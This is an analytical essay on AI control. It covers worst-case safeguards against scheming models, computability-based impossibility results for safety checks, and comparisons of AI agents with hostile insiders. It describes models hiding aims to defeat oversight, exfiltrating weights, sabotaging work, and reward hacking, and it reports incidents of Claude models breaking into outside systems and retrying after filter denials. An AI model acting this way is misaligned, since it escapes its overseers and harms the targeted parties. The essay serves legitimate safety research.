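# AI control as a response to impossibility results: what carries over from security engineering and what it still assumes

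## What AI control asks for

AI control is an approach to AI safety in which a company puts safeguards around an AI model that are meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the model is misaligned and tries to defeat them. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The safeguards are mostly familiar: limits on what the model can access, monitoring of what it does, human approval for consequential actions, and a way to shut it down. The requirement that they work against the model's own attempts to defeat them is less familiar.

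The approach comes largely from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* asks AI companies to ensure that their safety measures prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if the models are misaligned and deliberately try to subvert those measures. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood stated this more exactly in a podcast interview with Filan (2024), *27 – AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, in terms of scheming, which means hiding misaligned aims while working to defeat oversight. The company has to ensure that a bad outcome would be unlikely even if every model capable of scheming were doing so, with the best plan it could come up with.

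The company must say in advance which outcomes it wants to prevent. Shlegeris's leading example was a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) off the company's servers. He did not think this would be a catastrophe in itself, or that preventing it would be enough, but a company that prevents it can argue much more easily that nothing worse will happen. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt added sabotage of the work the models do, and was less sure that preventing this would be easy. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's plan for controlling the agents it uses internally, sorts the dangers into loss of control, sabotage of work and direct harm.

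Redwood Research also counts it as a success if the company catches the model in the act, reasoning that a company with such evidence is far more likely to shut the model down until it has a credible solution. The standard is therefore roughly that the model causes no catastrophe before someone notices it trying to, which is weaker than requiring that the model do no harm.

### An agent that writes software

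For example, a company might use an AI agent to write software. The agent reads the company's code, writes changes, tests them on a separate machine, and can propose changes to the live systems that customers are using. It cannot apply a change itself. Each proposal must first pass an overseer, which consists of the people and trusted software that judge what the agent does and can block it. The unacceptable outcome here is that one of the agent's changes reaches the live systems and destroys or leaks the customers' records.

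Such an agent will usually do its job. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), states that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) reported on a British evaluation in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online. Such actions may fall well short of a settled plan against the developers. In July 2026, Phuong and colleagues described current models as neither strategic nor egregiously misaligned, and presented control as preparation for models that might be.

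A model could also go wrong because somebody tampered with it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a foreign intelligence service corrupting a coding agent that banks, defence contractors and government agencies all rely on. The cause makes little difference for control, because the safeguards have to work however the model came to have bad aims.

Security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. An adversary is an agent that chooses its actions in response to the defences in order to defeat them. The threat model treats the software agent as an adversary even though nobody knows that it is one, much as a careful company plans for the possibility that some of its employees are compromised. A model treated this way is usually called "untrusted". A "trusted" component is one that the company assumes will not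 attack. Phuong and colleagues put all human employees in this class, together with AI models below a certain level of capability. A trusted model can still make errors or be tricked by an untrusted one.

### What an alignment claim and a proof would say about the agent

Alignment is the attempt to give a model the right aims. To claim that the software agent is aligned is to claim that it could write a change that leaks the records but will not, because it is trying to do what the company wants. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this a trustworthiness argument. Evaluators support it by observing the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations and arguing that it will go on behaving the same way in use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, ran this sort of test in a similar case, evaluating whether frontier models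 sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in an AI lab.

Good behavior in a test does not establish that a model has the right aims, because a misaligned model that expects to gain by waiting also behaves well. Redwood Research holds that no current technique lets evaluators tell whether a capable model is scheming. Greenblatt also said it is unclear whether training with better feedback makes a model more or less likely to act against its developers' interests.

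Control complements alignment. An AI can deliberately cause a catastrophe only if it has both the capability and the disposition to do so, as *near and medium term ai control safety cases* sets out. Alignment research works on the disposition, while control raises the level of capability the AI would need. Both have to fail for such a catastrophe to happen. In Redwood Research's example, if there is a 10% chance that the models are scheming, and control cuts the chance of catastrophe given scheming to 10%, the overall risk from scheming is 1%. Multiplying these figures doesn't require the two defences to be independent, because the figure for control is already conditional on scheming.

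Verification aims for a stronger guarantee than alignment testing or control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version with three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A verifier then produces a proof, which anyone can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In its strongest form the guarantee covers all inputs, which testing cannot achieve. The paper notes that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

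The most ambitious proof about the software agent would cover the model itself and show that no input leads it to propose a change that leaks the records. Results in computability theory rule out a general procedure for settling such questions about programs, and the number of possible inputs is a separate obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the count for a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens, the word-pieces it reads and writes. The number of possible inputs up to n tokens long grows as Vⁿ, and a verifier that can only query the model must in the worst case try a number of inputs proportional to that total. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ inputs ten tokens long. The count does not apply to sets of inputs with enough structure for a verifier to handle them symbolically, but the mixture of code, documents and messages that a working agent reads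 hardly has such structure. *BEAVER* (2025) more modestly computes reliable bounds on the probability that a model's response breaks a given rule.

The code that the agent writes is much easier to verify. A theorem prover can show that a program meets its specification whoever wrote it, and *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents producing security software together with such proofs, at roughly a twentieth to a fortieth of the former cost. Some defects survived. In one case the agent swapped two fields in the derivation of an encryption key. The proof still went through, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation of the same protocol. The specification evidently did not rule out the mistake. This mistake showed up as soon as the program ran against other software, but nothing in the proof guarantees that a deliberate flaw in the same gap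 would.

Proofs about the software around the agent start from nearly the same pessimism as control. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) assume that the model may emit any action its interface can express, and prove that the layer between the model and the outside world lets through only what a stated policy allows. For the software agent, such a proof might establish that no request can open the records database without approval, whatever the agent's goals and capabilities. The guarantee requires every external effect to pass through the verified interface, so it does not cover flaws in the underlying operating system, and the policy can refer only to things the interface registers. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and deception out of scope, so a proof can establish that a change was approved without establishing that the change matches its description. *AI Security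 Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that verification can secure access rules, isolation and a good share of the vulnerable components, but cannot remove all the risk.

### Worst-case about aims, limited in ability

The control claim about the agent leaves its aims open. Even if the agent is doing everything it can to get a destructive change into the live systems, the overseer will very probably block the change or catch the agent in the attempt. It helps to write this out. Let Π be the set of strategies that the agent is able to carry out, and S the safeguards. The claim is then:

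Pr(unacceptable outcome | π, S) ≤ ε, for every strategy π in Π

Here ε is the small probability the company is willing to accept. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example threshold for catastrophe. Removing S turns the formula into what they call an inability argument, the claim that the model could not cause the outcome even without safeguards.

The words "for every" make this a worst-case guarantee, one that covers every behaviour in a stated class. An average-case claim would be that one in ten thousand of the agent's changes causes an outage. That figure is useful for honest mistakes, which aren't aimed at weak spots. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that the frequency of bad cases matters when a random process produces the danger, but that their rarity offers little protection when something is optimising against the defender, because the optimiser selects for them.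 Cryptographers similarly assume an eavesdropper who reads every message. Usually there is no such person, but a method that survives the assumption also works in milder conditions.

Phuong and colleagues assume that all copies of an untrusted model share one hostile goal and do their best to coordinate and evade oversight. They do not expect real models to be this bad. They reason that control matters when alignment has already failed, and that overestimating the opponent is safer in that case.

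This pessimism covers what the agent wants and how hard it tries, but not what it is able to do. Π contains only the strategies that this particular agent can carry out with the skill, information and access it has. A more capable agent has a larger Π, and the worst probability over a larger set can rise but cannot fall. Safeguards that met the standard for one agent can therefore fail it for a more capable one, even if the safeguards haven't changed. Moon and Varshney's proof still holds for more capable agents because it covers every action the interface can express, but the tradeoff is that it covers fewer kinds of harm.

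Redwood Research knows of only one way to be confident, without a research breakthrough, that a model is not scheming, which is to use a model too weak to scheme. The trusted models that help watch the software agent are trusted because they are less capable than it is, but this also limits what they can notice. So the claim also holds only if the capability gap between the agent and whatever must check it stays small enough for the checking to work.

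A company also has to find out what is in Π, but it cannot list everything there. The usual substitute is a control evaluation, in which a red team (a group of people playing the attacker) searches for the best strategies available to the model and measures how often they would succeed. If the red team misses an attack that the model would have found, the estimate is too low. Redwood Research therefore requires the red team to be at least as good as the model at finding attacks. Even then, it suggests that when an evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1%, the real figure is probably more like 5% to 20%. Moon and Varshney class the assurance that control protocols give as "empirical", the weakest of their three grades, which seems reasonable given Redwood's figures.

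Researchers disagree somewhat about how weak a company may assume its model to be. Earlier work mostly aimed at safeguards that would withstand the best attacks known to humans. UK AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* argues that near-term models are unlikely to attack that well, and that developers can use what they know of a model's limits to design less burdensome safeguards. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it shrinks Π by assumption and relies more on measuring the model's abilities correctly. There is no dispute about the most powerful systems. Redwood Research does not expect its approach to work for arbitrarily powerful AI, Phuong and colleagues expect control to become infeasible for vastly superintelligent systems, and UK AISI thinks such systems would call for fundamental research breakthroughs. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) concludes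 that safety arguments for sufficiently advanced systems will have to rest on trustworthiness, because such arguments don't assume a limit on what the model can do.

Banerjee and Aarne describe control as accepting that we may never be certain about a system. Control instead assumes an opponent, which lets it draw on security engineering's long experience with opponents. But those opponents were people, and defenders could usually assume that their opponents did not hopelessly outmatch them. Which security methods still work when the guarded system is itself the intelligent opponent, and what do those methods still assume about its abilities?

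## What the impossibility results prove

The theorems that rule out a general safety check come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, however much time and memory it uses. Nobody disputes the two classical theorems, but their implications for AI are much less settled, and several published conclusions are stronger than their proofs support.

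### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program and input.

The proof supposes that such an algorithm, H, exists and derives a contradiction. A programmer could use H to write a program D that takes the text of any program as input and runs H to determine whether that program would halt when run on its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it stops only if H output "runs forever", and it runs forever only if H output "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

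Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but this method can't confirm that a program never halts, because one that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. Let φₓ be the function that program number x computes, which is undefined on inputs where the program never stops. Let P be a set of such functions, for example those whose outputs are all safe. If P contains at least one computable function but not all of them, no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether φₓ belongs to P.

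Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof. Suppose the function with no values at all lies outside P, and pick a program Q whose function lies inside it. For any T and I, write a new program that first runs T on I and, if that run ever ends, behaves exactly like Q. If T halts on I, the new program computes the same function as Q and so belongs to P. If T does not halt, the new program never produces anything and falls outside P. An algorithm for P would therefore solve the halting problem. (If the function with no values lies inside P, the same argument works with a Q from outside.)

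The theorem applies only to properties of a program's behaviour. A property of its text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long, can be easy to decide. The theorem also rules out only algorithms that are right about every program, so an algorithm can still be right about many programs and decline to answer about the rest.

### A program that runs another program and then does harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to AI. They suppose that an algorithm Harm(R, D) determines, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I and carries out two steps:

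1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and finishes in finite time.

T runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when it reaches step 2, which happens exactly when T halts on I. Applying the algorithm Harm to HaltHarm would thus determine whether T halts on I. Since no algorithm can do that for every T and I, Harm cannot exist.

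The proof is correct, but HaltHarm is a strange example of a program whose safety is hard to judge, because it is plainly unsafe. If it is given a T that stops at once, it goes on to do harm. No algorithm can sort all of its inputs into harmful and harmless ones. To make the safety of a whole program undecidable, one has to write T and I into the program's own text, so that each pair yields a different program, as the proof of Rice's theorem does.

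Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is incomputable. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Under this definition, containment requires the answer that Harm was supposed to compute. The definition excludes most of what an engineer would call containment, including any strategy that also blocks some harmless runs. Their control procedure either allows or disables an entire run, so it also excludes a safeguard that lets the program start but blocks its call to HarmHumans(). The theorem rules out only perfect prediction, a much weaker result than the paper's title suggests.

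The published paper partly accepts this. It allows that approximate methods can make progress, with an error rate that is at best arbitrarily small but never zero. The earlier preprint that Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) circulated under the same title does not include this concession.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In February 2021, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argued in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers study particular programs and can write them to be easy to analyse. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

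CSER could have made this logical point more strongly. Undecidability applies only to infinite families of questions. A single question, such as "does this program ever do harm?", always has an algorithm that answers it correctly, either the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no". The difficulty is finding out which. So the undecidability of safety in general does not imply that a given AI system cannot be proved safe.

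There is now good evidence of how well people can work out what particular programs do. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated their argument with "busy beavers", which are Turing machines (idealised computers with an endless tape and a fixed number of internal states) that run as long as possible before halting. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states and two symbols takes from a blank tape. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. In 2021, researchers still did not know whether about 40 of the five-state machines halt.

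*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870 by determining, for each of 181,385,789 machines, whether it halts. The whole proof was checked with the proof assistant Coq. Specialised algorithms handled all but 13 of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the loop by simply running the machine.

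The same work also shows that it can be hard, or even impossible within standard axioms, to prove that one particular machine never halts. A machine with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers is false, and one with 744 states halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported that Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, in roughly 17 million lines of code. Until then, nobody could establish that the 744-state machine runs for ever. A machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove that it never halts.

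CSER held that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That is true of the 748-state machine but less convincing for Antihydra, a six-state machine. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, finding S(6) requires solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard question about a simple rule for halving and tripling numbers. Nobody designed Antihydra to be difficult. Contributors to the busy beaver project found it in June 2024 while searching through small machines. Training a neural network is also a kind of search, so experience with carefully written software may be a poor guide to how easy neural networks are to analyse.

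Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection about particular programs. They wrote that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, but a superintelligent machine would take the state of the world as its input and need to be able to simulate any program. Questions about that machine would then include questions about every other program. CSER replied that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. It added that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, and we do not call people unpredictable in principle.

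A ban on arbitrary subroutines would seriously limit the software agent of the previous section, which runs new code whenever it tests a change. But whether a system is harmful can still be decidable even if it runs arbitrary programs. For example, if the test machine has no connection to the live systems, no program run on it can alter the customers' records, even though no algorithm can decide in general whether such a program will halt.

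Alfonseca and colleagues assume only that the machine can simulate any program and that its language contains a harmful operation. A machine that simulates whatever it receives and never calls that operation meets both conditions and is harmless on every input. Their conclusion also requires that the harmful act can depend on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. Useful agents often meet this requirement. The software agent decides what to propose based on its test results, so the rejoinder still partly holds.

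Even so, the theorem applies only to systems that are harmful on at least one input. If a fixed system is harmless on every input, an algorithm that always answers "harmless" is correct, so the question is decidable. If some inputs are harmful, the theorem shows that there may be no algorithm that identifies exactly which ones. This is a real difficulty for AI control, which involves using a model while assuming that it may be unsafe.

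### Building from parts already proved safe

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI for alignment. They propose that developers start from a finite set of models and operations that they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This yields infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction. The scheme assumes a "judge", a computable function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable.

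Melo and colleagues' main example is a neural network with a finite number of layers. Each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the network always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, a verifier can run it on all 2ᴸ of them and apply the judge to each result. This makes alignment decidable, but the check is far too slow to be practical. They therefore recommend a filter that applies the judge to each output as it is produced and replaces any rejected output with an acceptable default.

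An agent calls the model in a loop, and although each call halts, the loop may not. The judge also covers only one output at a time. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the total number of steps, after which the system must settle into one of a few final states. They suggest about 2⁵ states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

They also claim that guaranteeing that a system halts makes its alignment decidable. This is wrong unless the inputs are also bounded. Take a program that receives a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and gives an unacceptable output if T has halted by then and an acceptable one otherwise. This program halts on every n, but its outputs are all acceptable exactly when T never halts. An algorithm that could check the alignment of every always-halting program would therefore solve the halting problem. The neural network avoids this problem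 because its inputs have a fixed length. A fixed limit on total steps also avoids it, since a system that stops after k steps can read only a limited amount of input, so the practical proposal still works.

Finding operations that preserve the property may be harder than the example suggests. A finite running time carries over when developers combine parts, but many kinds of safety do not. It may be acceptable for the software agent to read a customer's record or to send a message to an outside server, but doing one after the other is a leak. Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge.

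### What exact checking costs when everything is finite

Real computers have finite memory. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states, so without new input it must eventually stop or repeat a state, and its halting is decidable in principle. Agarwal (2026) therefore notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that language models with fixed context windows and finite numerical precision fall outside Rice's theorem. The obstacle to verifying these systems is the amount of computation required.

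Agarwal, whose paper first appeared in March 2026, considers three demands on a procedure that certifies AI systems as aligned:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, with a guarantee that covers all inputs.
- Tractability: it finishes in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

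The paper argues that any two of these are achievable together but that all three are not, and it offers two separate reasons.

One is a "semantic barrier" from the complexity of verification. For ReLU networks, a common and fairly simple kind of neural network, checking even linear properties is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no polynomial-time procedure can check these properties correctly for every such network. For architectures that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem makes the problem undecidable.

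The other is a "statistical barrier" from learning theory. A procedure with limited time can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. With n trials, there is always an untested interval at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that interval, a sound verifier has to reject every aligned system whose θ is in the lower half.

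The statistical argument does not work for verifiers as Agarwal defines them, because the definition gives the verifier the system itself, including θ. The verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05 without testing any inputs. The barrier holds only for a verifier that can query a system but not inspect it, whereas a company has full access to the weights of its own models.

Even without this barrier, the three demands cannot all be met. If a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable, no procedure can be all three, so the semantic barrier is enough by itself. However, Agarwal's claim that the conflict would remain for ReLU networks even if P equalled NP does not hold.

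NP-completeness also describes only the hardest cases, so it does not establish that any given network is hard to check. Agarwal trained a small network with 32 hidden units to keep its output above 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast and sound method that tracks upper and lower bounds through the layers could certify up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive for the whole. This is better evidence of how loose the method's bounds are than of the conflict Agarwal says it confirms, because slower exact solvers can handle networks of this size.

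### Systems that modify themselves

In June 2026 Gumbau Mezquita argued that the obstruction comes back when a system changes itself. Suppose that developers have somehow verified a system. Can they tell in advance whether it will still be safe after its next modification? In the formal model, a rule Φ turns program x into its successor, program Φ(x). The theorem is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm decides for every x whether the modification preserves the program's status, so that x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The conditions are:

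- The effect of Φ depends only on what the program computes, not on how its text is written.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe and remains unsafe after modification.
- At least one safe program becomes unsafe.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping one's safety status, and it is valid. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system's successor will be safe, even if the current system is known to be safe. Lasting certification would then be possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

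The paper's example contradicts this. In it, "safe" means giving some output on every input, and the modification removes the program's output on every input except 0, so every safe program becomes unsafe. If the present system is known to be safe, an algorithm that always predicts "the next version will be unsafe" is therefore always right. The undecidability in the theorem came from not knowing whether the present system is safe, but the conclusion assumes that this is known.

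Other modifications do support a weaker conclusion. Suppose that the new version, on input n, treats the old version's output on 0 as the number of some program, runs that program for n steps, and hangs if the program has stopped by then. Even if we know that the old version answers every input, the new version will do so only if the chosen program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that in general. So some rules for self-modification defeat every method of prediction, but not all rules that meet the theorem's conditions do. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes can avoid the result. Developers can also stop the system after each change and check the new version before running it, though this causes delay and not every check is guaranteed to succeed.

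Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using a second AI to check the first starts an endless regress, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself have to be general and would need its own supervisor. But the proof assumes that each supervisor modifies itself, which auditing does not require. If developers leave the supervisor unchanged, they still need grounds for trusting it, but they do not have to predict its future versions.

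### Which demands a workaround can drop

Rice's theorem rules out a general safety check that covers every program and every input and gives an exact answer before the program runs. Each of these requirements has a workaround, meaning a method that drops or weakens the requirement and is still useful.

| Demand | Workaround | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Every program | Build only from a restricted language or from parts already proved safe | Developers must do without many useful programs, including safe ones |
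| Every input | Verify behaviour on a bounded set of inputs | There is no guarantee outside that set |
| An exact answer | Allow the answer "unknown", or accept some wrong answers | Some safe programs get no certificate, or some unsafe ones do |
| An answer before the program runs | Use an execution monitor, which watches the program run and intervenes before a forbidden step | Nobody learns in advance what the program would do |

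A method that gives up exactness can either leave some cases undecided or get some wrong. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes algorithms of the first kind for the busy beaver project, which answer "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". They may leave many machines undecided, but their "halts" and "does not halt" answers are certain. A method with an error rate, such as a virus scanner, always gives a verdict and is sometimes wrong. Agarwal puts nearly all current evaluation of AI models, including red-teaming and benchmark scores, in this second class.

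AI control combines several of these workarounds. It makes a claim about one particular agent, allows a small chance of failure, and relies heavily on safeguards that act while the agent is running.

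## How far an AI model resembles a hostile insider

How well security methods carry over to AI control depends on whether an AI model is an opponent and, if so, which kind of human opponent it most resembles. AI researchers were arguing about whether to treat AI as an opponent before Redwood Research proposed control.

### The argument over a security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long urged AI developers to adopt a security mindset. Engineers with this mindset expect any list of possible failures to be incomplete, so they try to design a system whose safety follows from a few simple assumptions that hold up under scrutiny, rather than only guarding against each failure on the list. Yudkowsky thinks AI needs this because a capable system searches through so many possible plans that the rarity of harmful ones offers little protection.

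In 2023 Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, objected that security is a poor model for alignment research. He argued that security differs from ordinary software engineering because the other side is "thinking back", meaning that an attacker studies the defence and changes plan. The training process, he said, does not adapt to frustrate developers, so they can respond to a bad result by changing the data and trying again. Pope also argued that developers had made great progress in getting models to infer what developers mean from limited examples. He cited an experiment in which researchers gave RoBERTa, an early language model, examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial cue. Versions pretrained on little text tended to learn the cue, while versions pretrained on much more tended to learn the rule.

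One critic replied that training, though neutral, is still a search for a program that scores well on a given measure and given data. Whether that program is an adversary depends on the measure and data the developers chose. If most choices lead to a misaligned model, developers need a security mindset to choose well. Pope and the critic agreed that training has no intent to deceive, but disagreed about how easy it is to choose a bad measure or bad data.

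Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since produced some evidence for the critic's view, in a 2026 investigation of four incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during tests. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to "reward hack", or collect reward by exploiting flaws in a training task. In a simplified simulation of a real cyberattack, this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. A habit of exploiting flawed tasks can apparently lead a model to act like an attacker, even though nothing in the training process works against the developers. But Anthropic also believes that fixing such tasks has made its newer models better behaved, which is what Pope would expect if nothing is actively resisting the fix.

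Pope conceded that if developers did create a misaligned AI, it would be thinking about how to counter them, and a security mindset would then be appropriate. Control is meant for that case. Pope's argument gives a reason to think scheming is less likely, but it doesn't address what a scheming model could do. If scheming is unlikely enough, control may not be worth doing, but a company that wants protection against a misaligned model still has to plan for an opponent.

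Yudkowsky has argued that developers should never build a system that searches for ways to harm them and then count on stopping it. This is also awkward for control, which is a plan for working with an opponent, because on this view a security mindset should lead developers to avoid having one in the first place.

One version of the argument does not assume hostility. Every safety measure rests on assumptions, such as that a test machine cannot reach the internet. A system that is very good at finding out what is true will tend to discover which of these assumptions are false, whatever its aims. It also needs a reason to exploit them, and the events of summer 2026 suggest that a difficult task can be enough.

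### Security against outsiders and against insiders

In 2025 Buck Shlegeris compared two kinds of security work at large technology companies. To guard against misuse by its users, a company such as Facebook relies on fixed limits enforced by software. For example, nothing a user types into the box for a new post should open another person's private messages. There are far too many users for staff to review everything they do, but users need only a few kinds of access, so the company can aim for a system that is safe whatever they enter.

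An insider is someone who can do harm with access they were given for legitimate work. Facebook's engineers, for example, need a lot of access. Some can reach the machines that hold user data, and any of them could hide something harmful in the code they write. Companies therefore have a second engineer review code before it goes live, or require several people to approve a sensitive command. These measures take human labour and depend on people reacting sensibly. They are practical because companies have relatively few engineers. Companies can also fire an engineer who tests the defences, or have them arrested, so insiders get few attempts.

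The two overlap. Security staff also investigate odd behaviour by outsiders, and companies give engineers pre-approved tools so that the engineers rarely need their full access.

Shlegeris argued that AI agents working inside a company combine the hard parts of guarding against engineers and guarding against users. They will need something like an engineer's access to do an engineer's work, and that access leaves too many openings for fixed rules to cover. They will also outnumber the people available to watch them, as users do. In his experience, security staff at AI companies expected agents to work through small, locked-down systems, as outsiders do, and were not preparing enough for agents with wide access. He was not sure, though, that agents would need such access.

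Many replies focused on that uncertain step. Software teams would also work faster if every developer had full control of the live systems, but most companies still do not allow it. Agents may even be easier to confine than people. Someone whose whole job was to repeat one step of a process a thousand times, asking permission each time, would quit, but an agent can do this indefinitely and can request access to particular records for each task with little delay. One respondent guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit with no more than 20% of the access. Another pointed out that a company can separate the machines that run a model from the tools the model uses, and investigate any leak between them.

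Others answered that the incentives favor fewer restrictions. An agent that handles a whole job is cheaper and probably works better, and each restriction makes work wait for a human. Much may depend on whether agents need a long memory and a continuous identity to do valuable work. If short-lived agents with narrow roles can do most jobs, the restrictions have little downside.

The software agent from the first section has a fairly narrow role. It can propose changes to the live systems, but a fixed rule stops it from applying them. This prevents many harms without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions. But the same permission lets the agent propose both useful and destructive changes, so someone or something still has to read each change and work out what it would do. Companies can therefore reduce their insider problem, as the replies suggest, but some of it will remain wherever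 an agent's work has consequences.

### How a model differs from a human insider

A company can dismiss, sue or report an employee who attacks it, and fear of this deters most people from trying. Nothing closely equivalent deters a single run of a model. A model with lasting aims might want to avoid retraining or withdrawal from use, since either would affect all its copies. But such a model has reason to wait until an attack is likely to succeed, which is less reassuring than an employee deciding not to attack at all.

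Deterrence may have even less effect on a model absorbed in a task. Anthropic reran parts of its most serious incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, with a filter that denied dangerous actions. After a denial, the model often tried something similar and ran into the filter again. Weak deterrence clearly helps the model, but a company can offset part of that advantage by ending a run at the first blocked action, which denies the model the repeated attempts an outsider gets.

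Reputation restrains people for much the same reason, and a copy that starts each task with no memory of the last has no reputation to protect. However, the company has a much richer record of a model than of any employee, because it can keep full transcripts and one copy's behavior is evidence about the others. After its first incidents came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass. It found nothing else as severe as the four incidents. Such records give the defender an advantage, although an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. A clean record is also weaker evidence if a model behaves well because the task looks like a test.

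An AI model can outnumber the people overseeing it because many copies can run at once, as Shlegeris argued, but the company can use copies too. Anthropic did so when it had Claude read through Claude's transcripts. This offsets the model's advantage only if the reviewing model is trustworthy, and in this case the reviewer came from the same family as the models under investigation.

Speed helps the model wherever its actions are checked only afterwards. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human turns during that time. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning may find the damage already done. If each consequential action has to wait for approval, the model's speed is no threat, but the company loses much of the benefit of a fast agent and will feel some pressure to loosen the rule.

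Human insiders also have interests of their own, which makes it harder for them to collude. Rules that require a second person's approval rely partly on this, so they offer less protection when the approver is a copy of the same model, which may have the same aims and make the same errors. Discipline is also harder when agents share a model. A company with 100 engineers can fire a bad one and lose 1% of its workforce, but if one of 100 agents running on the same model misbehaves, any remedy has to cover all 100. On balance this favours the model, because a company will be reluctant to withdraw a model that does so much of its work. However, a successful repair also reaches every copy.

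The developer's greatest advantage is that it can inspect, rerun and retrain a model. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether it was on the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was not, and broke into other people's systems. Later it recognised the mistake and stopped. An employer might reasonably have given a human employee some credit for stopping. An employer cannot rerun a person, but Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript and found that it usually continued the attack, so it had stopped partly by luck.

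Anthropic also showed copies of Mythos 5 the individual results that the model had seen during its own incident, without their context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been at the time. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence but that something about the task skewed its judgement.

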